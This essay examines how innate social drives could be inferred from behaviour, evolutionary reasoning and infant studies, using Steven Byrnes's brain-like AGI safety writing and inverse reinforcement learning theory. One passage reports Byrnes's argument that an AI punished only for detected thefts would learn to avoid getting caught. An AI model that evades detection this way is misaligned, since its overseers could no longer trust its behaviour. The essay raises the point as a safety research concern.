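# Inferring innate social drives from behaviour, evolution and psychiatric evidence

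## Innate drives and what a functional specification must contain

An innate drive is a source of reward, punishment or reaction that comes from an animal's genes rather than from learning. Hunger and pain are familiar examples. People probably also have social drives that underlie compassion, spite, shame and the wish for other people's good opinion, but how these work is unsettled. Researchers could find out by tracing the circuits cell by cell, but nobody has yet done this for a human brain. They can also infer these drives from indirect evidence by watching infants, running experiments on animals, reasoning about what natural selection would have favoured, and studying people whose social motives are unusual.

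In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, asks for "legible pseudocode", a program outline that a person can read. It must fit how people behave, what evolution would plausibly have produced, and an account of how neurons could run it. Each requirement makes up for a weakness in the others. Evolutionary reasoning may explain why a wish for admiration would have helped our ancestors without showing what triggers it. A rule that matches behaviour perfectly may require information that the relevant neurons never receive.

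The motive is an engineering problem. Suppose someone uses the brain's learning principles to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual work people can do. Its source code would contain a "reward function slot", where the programmers can define what counts as good or bad for the system however they like. Byrnes says in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that nobody knows what to put there to make the system care whether people live or die. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) starts with a team that has such a system running and needs to know what code to write.

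Human social drives sometimes lead to kindness, so they are obvious candidates for an AI's innate drives. Byrnes does not propose copying all of them, since they also lead to bloodlust, status-seeking and teenage angst. Without outside pressure, AI developers would probably leave social drives out. High-functioning sociopaths have social drives very unlike most people's, yet they can talk, plan and do mathematics. In *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), an early part of the series, Byrnes takes this as a sign that intelligence does not need the usual social drives.

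All of this assumes that AI will be brain-like. Adam Marblestone, whose Asterisk magazine essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* broadly supports Byrnes, grants that the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough. The question about human beings would still need an answer.

### Rewards, reflexes, values and goals

A reward function is the rule that assigns reward or punishment to situations and so steers what a learner comes to want. It can be very short. AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself board games, can learn from +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that swapping the signs would make the same learning algorithm extremely good at losing.

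A reflex does not depend on a learning system. When a dark shape expands in the upper part of a mouse's visual field, often because a bird is swooping down, a circuit in the brainstem makes the mouse run, even if it has never been attacked before. A learned value is a prediction of reward or punishment. For example, after a few frights an animal becomes uneasy about the place where they happened, though its genes contain nothing about that place. Getting out of debt is an example of a goal. No gene refers to debt, and the goal develops from innate drives acting on concepts that the person has learned.

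Adult behaviour mostly puts goals and learned values on view. A specification of a drive has to describe what lies underneath them.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for information-processing systems and illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because of what shopping requires. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows some procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the implementational level, it consists of gears or transistors. Someone can describe the register at one level without knowing the levels below it.

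A functional specification states what a drive responds to, under which conditions and with what output, but not which cells implement it. This places it at Marr's computational level, and partly at the algorithmic level when the order of steps matters. Byrnes's pseudocode is algorithmic. The demand for a neural account connects it to the implementation level without determining the wiring. Byrnes notes that one variable in a diagram might correspond to a single cell group in the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain), to two groups that inhibit each other, or to no separate group.

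Marr's top level also covers what a computation is for, which is hard to state exactly for an evolved circuit. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a hypothetical case in which the "spider detector" in our heads also responds to an odd visual pattern that is unrelated to spiders but happened to accompany danger in the ancestral past. Selection would have kept that response too, so the detector's purpose would not be exactly to detect spiders. A specification is therefore safer if it lists what triggers the detector rather than what the detector is supposed to find.

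### The parts of a specification

A complete specification has five parts: the cues that trigger the drive, the internal state that gates it, its outputs, its strength relative to other drives, and its timing in development. The outputs can include reward or punishment, reflexes, shifts of attention and signals that control learning.

Hunger shows why the gate and the outputs need separate entries. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes interprets one population of neurons in the hypothalamus as following roughly this rule: if the body is under-nourished, produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, reduce fertility, slow growth and dull pain. "Food is rewarding" would capture one of these five effects and omit the condition on all of them. The standard example for timing is the gosling, which follows whatever suitable object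 it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is usually its mother, but boots and boxes can also trigger the response. A description without the time window would wrongly predict that geese keep forming attachments to new objects throughout their lives.

Fear of spiders is a simple enough case for trying to fill in every part. As pseudocode, it might look like this:

```
WHEN     a small, leggy, skittering shape is in view
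IF       (state of the animal: unknown)
THEN     turn eyes and head towards it
         hold attention on it
         raise arousal; punish
         train a predictor to expect this reaction
STRENGTH (against food, curiosity, company: unknown)
FROM     (some age: disputed)
```

Researchers have studied the trigger a good deal. Byrnes expects the innate detector to be crude, responding to blobs and motion textures, so it would fire at centipedes and miss an odd-looking venomous spider that sits still. In *The fear of spiders* (Frumento, Frumento and colleagues, 2024), 45 volunteers used a tablet to alter holographic spiders until they looked as dangerous or as harmless as possible. They made the dangerous spiders hairy and thick-bodied, with spider-like movement, and the harmless ones hairless and slim, with movement closer to a butterfly's. On a scale where 1 is fully spider-like motion,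 the dangerous spiders averaged 0.75 and the harmless ones 0.40. These features are useful candidate cues, but the volunteers were adults, whose judgements of danger draw on everything they had learned about spiders.

The boundary of the category is also unclear. Landová, Janovcová and colleagues (2021), in *Specificity of spiders among fear- and disgust-eliciting arthropods*, had 968 people rate pictures and found a "spider-like" group that also included whip spiders and camel spiders. *Emotions triggered by live arthropods shed light on spider phobia* used live animals and set a wider boundary that included all chelicerates, the group that includes scorpions. It proposes that scorpions were the original danger and that the fear spread from them to spiders. But Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs,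 and snakes*, tracked people's eyes and found no evidence of fear generalising between spiders and scorpions. The animals that distracted spider-fearful people were spiders and crabs.

Among the outputs, attention has fairly direct support. *Do Spiders Ride on the Fear of Scorpions?* cites an experiment on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice things one is not looking for. In the experiment, 53% of people spotted and identified a spider, but only 10% spotted and identified a housefly. The paper describes the wider evidence on spiders as mixed.

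The learning output is more theoretical. People get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them, with nothing in view for a detector to detect. Byrnes explains this with a short-term predictor, a learned circuit that takes in whatever the cortex is currently representing and predicts an innate reaction. In the simplest version, each connection changes by

learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × activity of the input.

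Once it has learned, the predictor can trigger the reaction by itself. But if a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the rule as it stands would attach the fright to the singer. Byrnes proposes that the detector also draws attention to the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and that the learning rate stays at zero unless attention is on what the eyes are seeing. The fright then attaches to legs, webs and that corner of the basement. Without the attention output, the same drive would produce a different set of fears.

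The gate is blank because neither Frumento and colleagues nor *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* (Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues, 2017), which tested infants, varied the viewer's state. Someone who is starving, or holding a child, may react differently. There is only slightly more evidence about strength. Clinical fears of spiders and snakes affect 1 to 5 percent of people, and more than a third report a strong dislike, but those figures describe variation between people. They don't measure how much weight a person gives to avoiding a spider relative to reaching a meal.

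Researchers disagree most openly about timing. Hoehl and colleagues showed sixteen six-month-olds pictures of spiders and flowers, matched for colour, size and brightness, and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. The infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers. But the same infants' pupils widened by 0.16 mm for both snakes and fish, so they may have been responding to animals in general. In a second experiment, each infant saw only snakes or only fish, and pupils widened more for snakes (0.29 mm) than for fish (0.17 mm). In a commentary, Denzer (2018) objects that the study assumes an ancient threat without offering zoological or fossil evidence for it.

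Even a clean finding of arousal at six months would fit two specifications. In the first, the fear itself is innate and fades with safe experience. In the second, Martin Seligman's idea of preparedness, the genes supply only a readiness to learn this fear. Only the first requires a punishment line in the pseudocode.

### Two subsystems

Whether the trigger line could simply have read "spider" depends on how the brain is organised. Byrnes hypothesises that the brain has two parts, a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and consists mainly of the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. On his account, it learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are at first no more useful to the animal than chance and become useful through experience. Genes determine much about this subsystem, including its learning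 rules and large-scale wiring, but do not supply it with ready-made knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives and has its own crude senses.

Byrnes holds that the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems. His two-subsystem model resembles the discredited "triune brain", but he rejects the claim that newer layers evolved on top of a reptilian core.

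*"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026) gives three arguments that parts of the brain learn from scratch. Some developmental researchers hold that the cortex does not yet control a newborn's movements, so the brainstem would have to control whatever a newborn does well. The cortex also looks broadly similar throughout, although it handles vision, speech and planning, and a single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain that. Finally, the cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix their inputs at random on a small scale, and a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection. If the mixing is random, evolution cannot have fixed in advance what the results mean, so whatever uses them has to learn it. This last argument is strong where it applies, but not every area of cortex has such cells, and the direct evidence of randomness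 comes from fruit flies.

Marblestone also cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if the brain's detailed evolved instructions were located there, but it might also be because these regions control breathing, temperature and hormones, regardless of what the cortex does.

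Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whom Byrnes lists as opponents, would probably reject the hypothesis because they hold that evolution built specialised mechanisms into the mind. So would anyone who thinks evolution "pretrained" the cortex, like a neural network that already has useful skills before it starts a new task. Some even dispute that the brain does reinforcement learning at all, though Byrnes thinks this disagreement is largely about how broadly to define the term. He is confident in the hypothesis mostly because assuming it has helped him explain many facts, which is hard for an outsider to check. Asterisk's description of the theory as "far from validated in its details" seems fair.

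If the cortex comes with innate modules, one of them might recognise a cheat or a rival, and the trigger line of a specification could simply use the word "cheat" or "rival". If the cortex learns from scratch, the trigger has to be something that a fixed circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus can detect, directly or indirectly.

### The symbol grounding problem

For social drives, the indirect route is hard to find. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics stings because it implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. On Byrnes's account, an innate circuit produces the sting, but the belief that should trigger it is a pattern of activity in the listener's cortex, one of a vast number of unlabelled learned patterns.

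The genes cannot simply connect the right neurons to the circuit, because the listener formed the concepts of Rita, politics and innuendo within one lifetime, in cells that no gene could have picked out beforehand. Learning can make the connection only if something produces a teaching signal at the right moments. For spiders, the crude detector produces that signal, but no shape or movement reliably marks the fact that someone thinks you are stupid. Knowing roughly where in the cortex to look would not help much either, because hearing that one person finds you attractive and hearing the same about another involve the same kinds of data and may produce very different feelings.

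This difficulty is called the symbol grounding problem, a name Marblestone traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Here, the problem is how fixed innate circuits can respond to concepts that each brain learns for itself and does not label. Byrnes admits that they may not be able to, in which case the learning-from-scratch hypothesis is wrong. His preferred answer is that the circuits detect brief, involuntary simulations of other people's feelings, and he has since used this idea in a proposed circuit for sympathy and the wish for approval.

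Whichever answer is right, the problem changes what counts as a specification. "Feel bad when an acquaintance thinks poorly of you" describes people well enough, but nobody could run it as a program, because its trigger consists entirely of learned concepts. A programmer writing a reward function for a learning system would face the same problem, since the code must refer to concepts the system has not yet formed. We therefore need to find out which parts of a specification we can determine from evidence above the level of cells, and which of the remaining parts would matter to someone building the system.

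## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

The most obvious way to look for a drive is to watch what an animal does and ask what it gains. Inverse reinforcement learning formalises this by inferring a reward function from the behaviour of the agent that pursues it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped that solving it would help machines learn skills from experts and help scientists find the reward function that a "natural system" is optimising.

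The usual set-up describes the world as a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent follows the policy that earns the most reward over time, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The observer knows the states, actions and probabilities, sees the policy, and tries to infer the reward.

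A reward function R fits the observed policy if no other action would have served the agent better in any state. Ng and Russell proved that this is the same as requiring, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a holds the probabilities if the agent took action a instead. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The whole expression is therefore the advantage of the observed action over a, and it must never be negative.

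Many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. One of them is R = 0, because every action then earns the same reward. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They propose choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but there is no reason to expect evolved drives to maximise that margin.

Any reward function that fits an animal's behaviour is enough to predict what it will do in its usual surroundings. To predict behaviour in new circumstances, we need the rewards that the agent actually faces, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that people's decision rules change when their circumstances change, so past patterns are a poor guide to what people will do under a new policy.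 A programmer who wants to copy a human social drive into an AI also needs the actual rewards, since the AI's circumstances will be very unlike ours.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes no decision. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. But the change must apply to the whole reward function. Doubling the reward for company but not for food can change how an animal chooses between them.

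Reward shaping is a less obvious case. Give every state s a number Φ(s), chosen however you like, and replace the reward for moving from s to s' by action a with

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The first part of each bracket cancels the second part of the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

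Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1 when an infant is beside its mother and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then adds a reward of 0.9 when the infant reaches her, a punishment of 0.1 for every moment it stays, and a punishment of 1 when it leaves. If the infant reaches her and stays for good, the small punishments have a discounted total of 0.9, which cancels the reward for reaching her. An infant with these added feelings would behave just like one without them, even though a functional specification is supposed to list outputs such as joy at reunion and distress at parting.

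Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that, apart from rescaling, adding shaping terms is the only change to a reward function that is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every environment.

Even more reward functions are indistinguishable in a single known environment. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with unlimited data of various kinds. Some of this ambiguity arises when rewards depend on how an action turns out. Suppose half the people someone helps smile in return. A drive that gives a reward of 2 for a smile and nothing otherwise has the same average reward as one that gives 1 for every act of help. The two drives would lead to the same choices until smiles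 became more or less common.

Skalse and colleagues also proved a stronger result about moving to a new environment. For any true reward function and any chosen set of values, some other reward function fits everything the agent did in the old environment but takes those values wherever actions have different consequences in the new one. This assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which seems right for social rewards.

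An agent's mistakes can make its reward function easier to infer. An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Many methods instead model the agent as noisily rational, meaning that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. In one common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is how the action compares with the best available and β sets how reliably the agent chooses well. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much worse it was than the best action. Skalse and colleagues proved that such behaviour leaves only two kinds of ambiguity about the reward function, which are shaping and the trade-offs between outcomes illustrated by smiles.

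Cao and colleagues calculate how much ambiguity remains for a similar noisy agent. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy contains only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, which correspond to the long-run value of being in each state. In a maze with 127 positions, even perfect knowledge of a mouse's habits would leave 127 numbers undetermined. This is because the mouse's behaviour depends on both the reward it gets now and the reward it expects later, and observing it in one environment does not separate the two.

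### Separating what an agent wants from how it plans

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

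Without assumptions about how an agent turns rewards into actions, any reward function fits any behaviour, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose a woman comforts a crying friend. In a fully rational account, comforting earns her a reward of 1, anything else earns her 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward. In an anti-rational account, comforting earns her −1, anything else earns her 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Both accounts predict that she will comfort her friend. The same reversal works on more realistic explanations. If she seems to want her friend to feel better and to be fairly good at bringing that about, her behaviour also fits an account in which she wants her friend to suffer and consistently goes about it the wrong way. Watching her in more situations would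 not show which account is right, because both predict the same behaviour in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the mirror image is about as simple as the original explanation in any reasonable programming language, though most people would reject it as contrived. They measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and turning an explanation into its mirror image adds only two minus signs to the program. They also proved that the crude accounts, with the behaviour itself written in as the reward, are among the simplest explanations.

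They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is far from the simplest, since it would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proof depends partly on the assumption that the programming language is "reasonable". One could design a language in which the sensible account is very short, but it would be odd to rest a theory of human motives on that choice.

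We need something besides behaviour and simplicity to choose between these explanations. Researchers usually assume that the agent is rational apart from random noise. This rules out the mirror image, but it leads us to misread people whose mistakes are systematic. Under this assumption, someone who keeps checking their phone at dinner would appear to want to, even if they always regret it. Armstrong and Mindermann say that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People seem to share many of these, since we often agree about what others want and where they go wrong.

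I think we have better outside evidence for innate drives than for human values in general, some of it from biology. A starving animal that found eating unpleasant would leave few descendants, so we can be confident that eating when hungry is rewarding. The mirror-image explanation flips the sign of every reward at once, so if the same planner serves both hunger and friendship, getting the sign right for hunger also gets it right for friendship. This argument establishes only the sign, and it doesn't cover behaviour that bypasses the planner, such as a mouse's reflexive dash from a looming shadow. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against assuming that people aim to maximise their reproductive fitness, which they plainly do not.

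Evidence about the brain's learning rules would narrow the range of possible planners, and Byrnes's two-subsystem hypothesis would do the same for reward functions, because it allows only triggers that a fixed circuit can detect, directly or indirectly. A drive inferred using these assumptions could be wrong if they are wrong.

### Three helpers

A small example shows how these problems affect social drives. Helping someone reduces the helper's reward by 0.5. Other people see nine in ten acts of help, and the helper cannot tell beforehand which ones they will see.

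Suppose two people each lose 0.5 in reward by helping someone. The first gets a reward of 1 from the other person's relief, so helping nets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The second gets a reward of 1 for being seen to help, which happens 90% of the time, so helping nets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Both help every time. We can tell them apart by making it obvious that nobody is watching. The first still nets 0.5 and helps, while the second would net −0.5 and doesn't help.

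A third helper also gets 1 when someone sees it help, but when nobody is there it gets 0.6 from imagining an observer. Alone, it nets 0.1, so it helps.

| Helper | Source of reward | Average net when it can't tell who is watching | Net when it knows nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The other person's relief (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | Being seen to help (1) | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Third | Being seen (1) or imagining it (0.6) | 0.46 | 0.1 |

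An experimenter who varied only whether an audience was present would put the third helper in the same class as the first. Varying the cost of helping as well seems to distinguish them. At a cost of 0.7, the first helper helps both in public and in private. The third helps only in public, because its net reward is 0.3 there and would be −0.1 in private.

A fourth helper might get a reward of 0.6 from the other person's relief and another 0.4 from being seen. It will sacrifice up to 1 to help in public and up to 0.6 in private, exactly like the third. No combination of sacrifice and audience can distinguish the two, although only the fourth cares about the other person.

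To distinguish the third helper from the fourth, an experimenter would have to change what they imagine. If both came to believe that any observer would disapprove of helping, the third helper's private reward should disappear and the fourth's should remain. Psychologists have run experiments on why people help, but they cannot control a person's thoughts as directly as they can control the person's circumstances.

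### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. The second helper's reward is behaviourist, because a camera could record everything it depends on, but the third helper's is not. Byrnes says that non-behaviourist rewards are rare in reinforcement learning textbooks, where the main example is a curiosity reward, but he thinks they are central to human social life.

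In his example, an important person says something confusing to you, and an hour later you realise it was a compliment. You feel good at that moment, though nothing around you has changed. He attributes this to Approval Reward, which comes from believing that someone feels good about you. He thinks people can also get a weaker dose by imagining how they look to a friend or an idol, and that this habit produces pride. He would not be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day. That number is a guess, but if the habit is anywhere near as common as he thinks, the third helper is a better model of most people than the second.

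The first helper may not be so simple either. Byrnes's Sympathy Reward depends on believing that a friend feels good, not on the friend's actual state. If you wrongly think your friend has recovered, you still feel the relief.

Thought-dependent rewards are harder to infer than behaviourist ones for two reasons. First, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the observer can see the state on which the reward depends. When part of that state is a thought, two moments that look identical from outside can carry different rewards, and the observer has to guess at the difference. Second, thinking is itself an action. The third helper can get its reward by turning its attention to an imaginary audience, and a record of its movements would not show this.

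The reward an adult experiences may also differ from the innate drive behind it. On Byrnes's account, no gene specifies the 0.6. It comes from a short-term predictor like the one for spiders, except that this one learns only while other people are physically present. Thinking about an absent friend can still trigger it, but the predictor isn't learning then, so the imagined approval stays rewarding. If this is right, the second and third helpers could have been born with the same reward for real approval, though the third would also need an innate mechanism that controls when the predictor learns. A reward function fitted to the third helper's adult behaviour would include a reward for private good deeds, which the genes do not specify.

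Byrnes uses a closely related ambiguity to argue that behaviourist rewards are dangerous in AI. If trainers can punish only the thefts they detect, a punishment for stealing looks the same as a punishment for getting caught, so he expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

### What a change of environment can recover

When everything that matters to the agent is visible, we can learn much more about its reward function by changing its environment. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might also like a square y that lies on one of those paths, but its behaviour in this maze would not reveal that. If we move the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x.

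They first consider an experimenter who can rearrange the world at will. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. Each round eliminates half the candidates, so finding the best of 100 states takes seven rounds. The same method finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in a middling state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the value of the middling state on a scale from worst to best. Because the experimenter can test all the states in parallel, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

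Real experimenters have less power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. When a program chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes. It fell only to 0.97 with the better of two methods that picked mazes at random, so the choice of experiments matters as well as their number. But the simulated agents planned perfectly. A reward of zero everywhere also still fitted everything they did, so the method has to rule that out by assumption.

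Cao and colleagues show that observing behaviour in two environments, or from two agents that share a reward function but discount the future differently, is enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, provided the environments or discount rates differ in the right way. An impatient agent and a patient one give the same weight to an immediate reward but different weights to a later one, so differences in their behaviour can separate immediate from later rewards. If no reward function fits both agents, one of the assumptions is wrong.

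Those assumptions are demanding. The observer must know how noisy the agents are and how much they discount the future, and the reward for each action in each state must be the same in both environments. The second helper violates the last condition if we record its reward simply as "0.9 for helping", because that number changes when the audience leaves. To avoid this, we have to include the audience in the description of the state, so we must already suspect that it matters. Cao and colleagues add that when two environments are too similar, small errors in measuring behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

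Watching an agent while it learns gives us different information from watching an expert. An expert rarely goes anywhere it has learned to avoid, so we can infer little from its behaviour about the rewards there. A beginner enters those places by mistake, and we can see what it does next. This is a good reason to study young animals when inferring innate drives.

Even a complete record of learning may not reveal the reward function. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with matching expectations about which actions are good. Given the same experiences, the two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. A chick that enjoys every step towards its mother could therefore behave just like one that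 hatches already expecting good things near her. Behaviour alone could not decide between these explanations, but Byrnes's hypothesis would favour the first, because a brain part that learns from scratch cannot start with useful expectations.

### Worms and mice

Researchers have applied these methods to real animals, mostly in settings where they already had a good idea of what the animals wanted. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018), a study of the roundworm *C. elegans*, is one of the clearest cases. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later move towards that temperature, while worms starved at that temperature move away from it. The researchers raised worms at 20°C, put 80 to 150 of them at a time on plates with a temperature gradient of 14–20°C, 17–23°C or 20–26°C, and tracked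 them for 60 minutes.

The researchers needed several assumptions to get a definite answer. They described a worm's state by the temperature and how fast it was changing, partly because earlier work had found that the AFD pair of sensory neurons responds to changes in temperature. They assumed that a worm left to itself keeps going in roughly the same direction, and that departing from this carries a penalty. The chance of moving to a new state is then proportional to the chance of moving there if left to itself, multiplied by exp(v), where v is the long-run value of the new state. They also required similar states to have similar values.

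For well-fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They headed for that temperature and tended to move along lines of constant temperature. A model that included the rate of temperature change predicted their next moves better than a model with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Starved worms used only temperature. The method revealed little about sharp turns, which made up a small part of the data.

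This inference successfully recovers part of a specification that the spider example in the previous section had to leave blank. Feeding changes both what the worm seeks and which information it uses. But the worm's genes cannot contain a preference for 20°C, because the researchers chose that temperature. The inferred reward function describes something the worm had learned. The innate rule behind it might be to seek temperatures that went with food and avoid temperatures that went with hunger. Testing that would require worms raised at other temperatures.

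Mice pursue more than one goal, so *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models an animal as switching between several reward functions. Two groups of 10 mice, one of them short of water, explored a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for 7 hours. The analysis used 200 trajectories from one group and 207 from the other, and found two "intentions" in each. Thirsty mice headed straight for the water port, then gradually returned to the entrance and stayed there. The other mice alternated between wandering around the maze and returning to the entrance.

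The researchers called these intentions "thirsty", "tired" and "exploring". "Thirsty" has good support, because the experimenters controlled the mice's access to water. "Tired" is a guess about why a mouse sits at the entrance, since a mouse that felt safer there would leave the same tracks. Experimenters would have to tire the mice or make the entrance less safe to tell the two explanations apart.

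*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) used labyrinth data to compare a new method with older ones. The new method's reward maps matched the reference maps better than those of IQ-Learn, a standard method, but both methods relied on an earlier study's division of the animals' behaviour into tasks. A third method did not use that division but used specially selected data. According to the paper, such selection could distort the natural pattern of behaviour, and the third method cannot handle animals moving freely through continuous space.

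A better test would compare an inferred reward with something measured inside the animal. One candidate is dopamine, a chemical that carries a reward-related teaching signal in the brain. Even a correctly inferred reward would not match dopamine perfectly, because dopamine seems to track the difference between actual and expected reward more closely than reward itself.

Dopamine also varies a lot from one trial to the next, so *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) drops the assumption that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. Older methods match only the average return, so they cannot distinguish a steady reward from an erratic one with the same average. Wu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of returns and infer a spread of possible rewards for each action. The third helper's rewards would show a similar spread if an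 observer could measure them, because they depend on what the helper is imagining. The width of the spread would suggest that something hidden was affecting the reward, but the observer could not tell from it what that was.

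## Evidence from infants and young children

Infants have had little time to learn, so their behaviour reflects fewer of the learned values and goals that hide an adult's innate drives. A baby that does something within an hour of birth has had few experiences that could have taught it to. The philosopher Carruthers, who defends innate mental traits in *Innateness in Mind*, counts early appearance as evidence that a trait is unlearned. The case is stronger if the trait also develops reliably in very different upbringings and natural selection would plausibly have favoured it.

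But learning starts before birth. According to *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?*, newborns cry with a melody that follows the typical pitch pattern of the language around them, and fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy move their lips in response to their mother's speech. An innate drive may also mature after birth, as sexual desire does. Carruthers accepts that some unlearned knowledge probably appears late, but leaves it aside because it is hard to distinguish from learned knowledge. A list of innate drives based on what newborns do could therefore include things they have learned and omit drives that mature later.

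Infants can't follow instructions or describe their feelings, so researchers mostly record whether they look, reach or turn away. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. McMillan and colleagues point out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that the usual tasks rarely show which. In a functional specification, looking is much better evidence of what captures an infant's attention than of what the infant finds rewarding.

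### Newborns and faces

In *Visual Following and Pattern Discrimination of Face-like Stimuli by Newborn Infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 babies at a median age of nine minutes. They moved head-shaped pictures slowly past each baby and measured how far it turned its eyes and head to follow them. The babies followed a simple drawing of a face further than the same features scrambled, and followed a blank outline least.

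Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues (1991), in *Newborns' Preferential Tracking of Face-like Stimuli and Its Subsequent Decline*, repeated the experiment with babies in their first hour of life. The babies' eyes again followed the face further than the scrambled version. In older infants this preference faded during the second month, whereas we would expect it to grow if babies had simply learned that faces are interesting.

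Morton and Johnson explained this pattern with a two-process model in *CONSPEC and CONLERN* (1991). The first process, Conspec, is innate and turns the baby towards anything that looks something like three dark blobs, two above and one below. Morton and Johnson placed it in older parts of the brain below the cortex, probably including the superior colliculus, which helps direct the eyes. The second process, Conlern, is a system in the cortex that gradually learns to recognise individual faces. Conspec provides Conlern with plenty of faces to learn from. Once the cortex takes over control of looking, at around two months, babies follow crude drawings less eagerly.

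Byrnes proposes the same arrangement for spiders. The face detector could be very crude, because almost everything near a newborn that has two dark patches above a third is a face.

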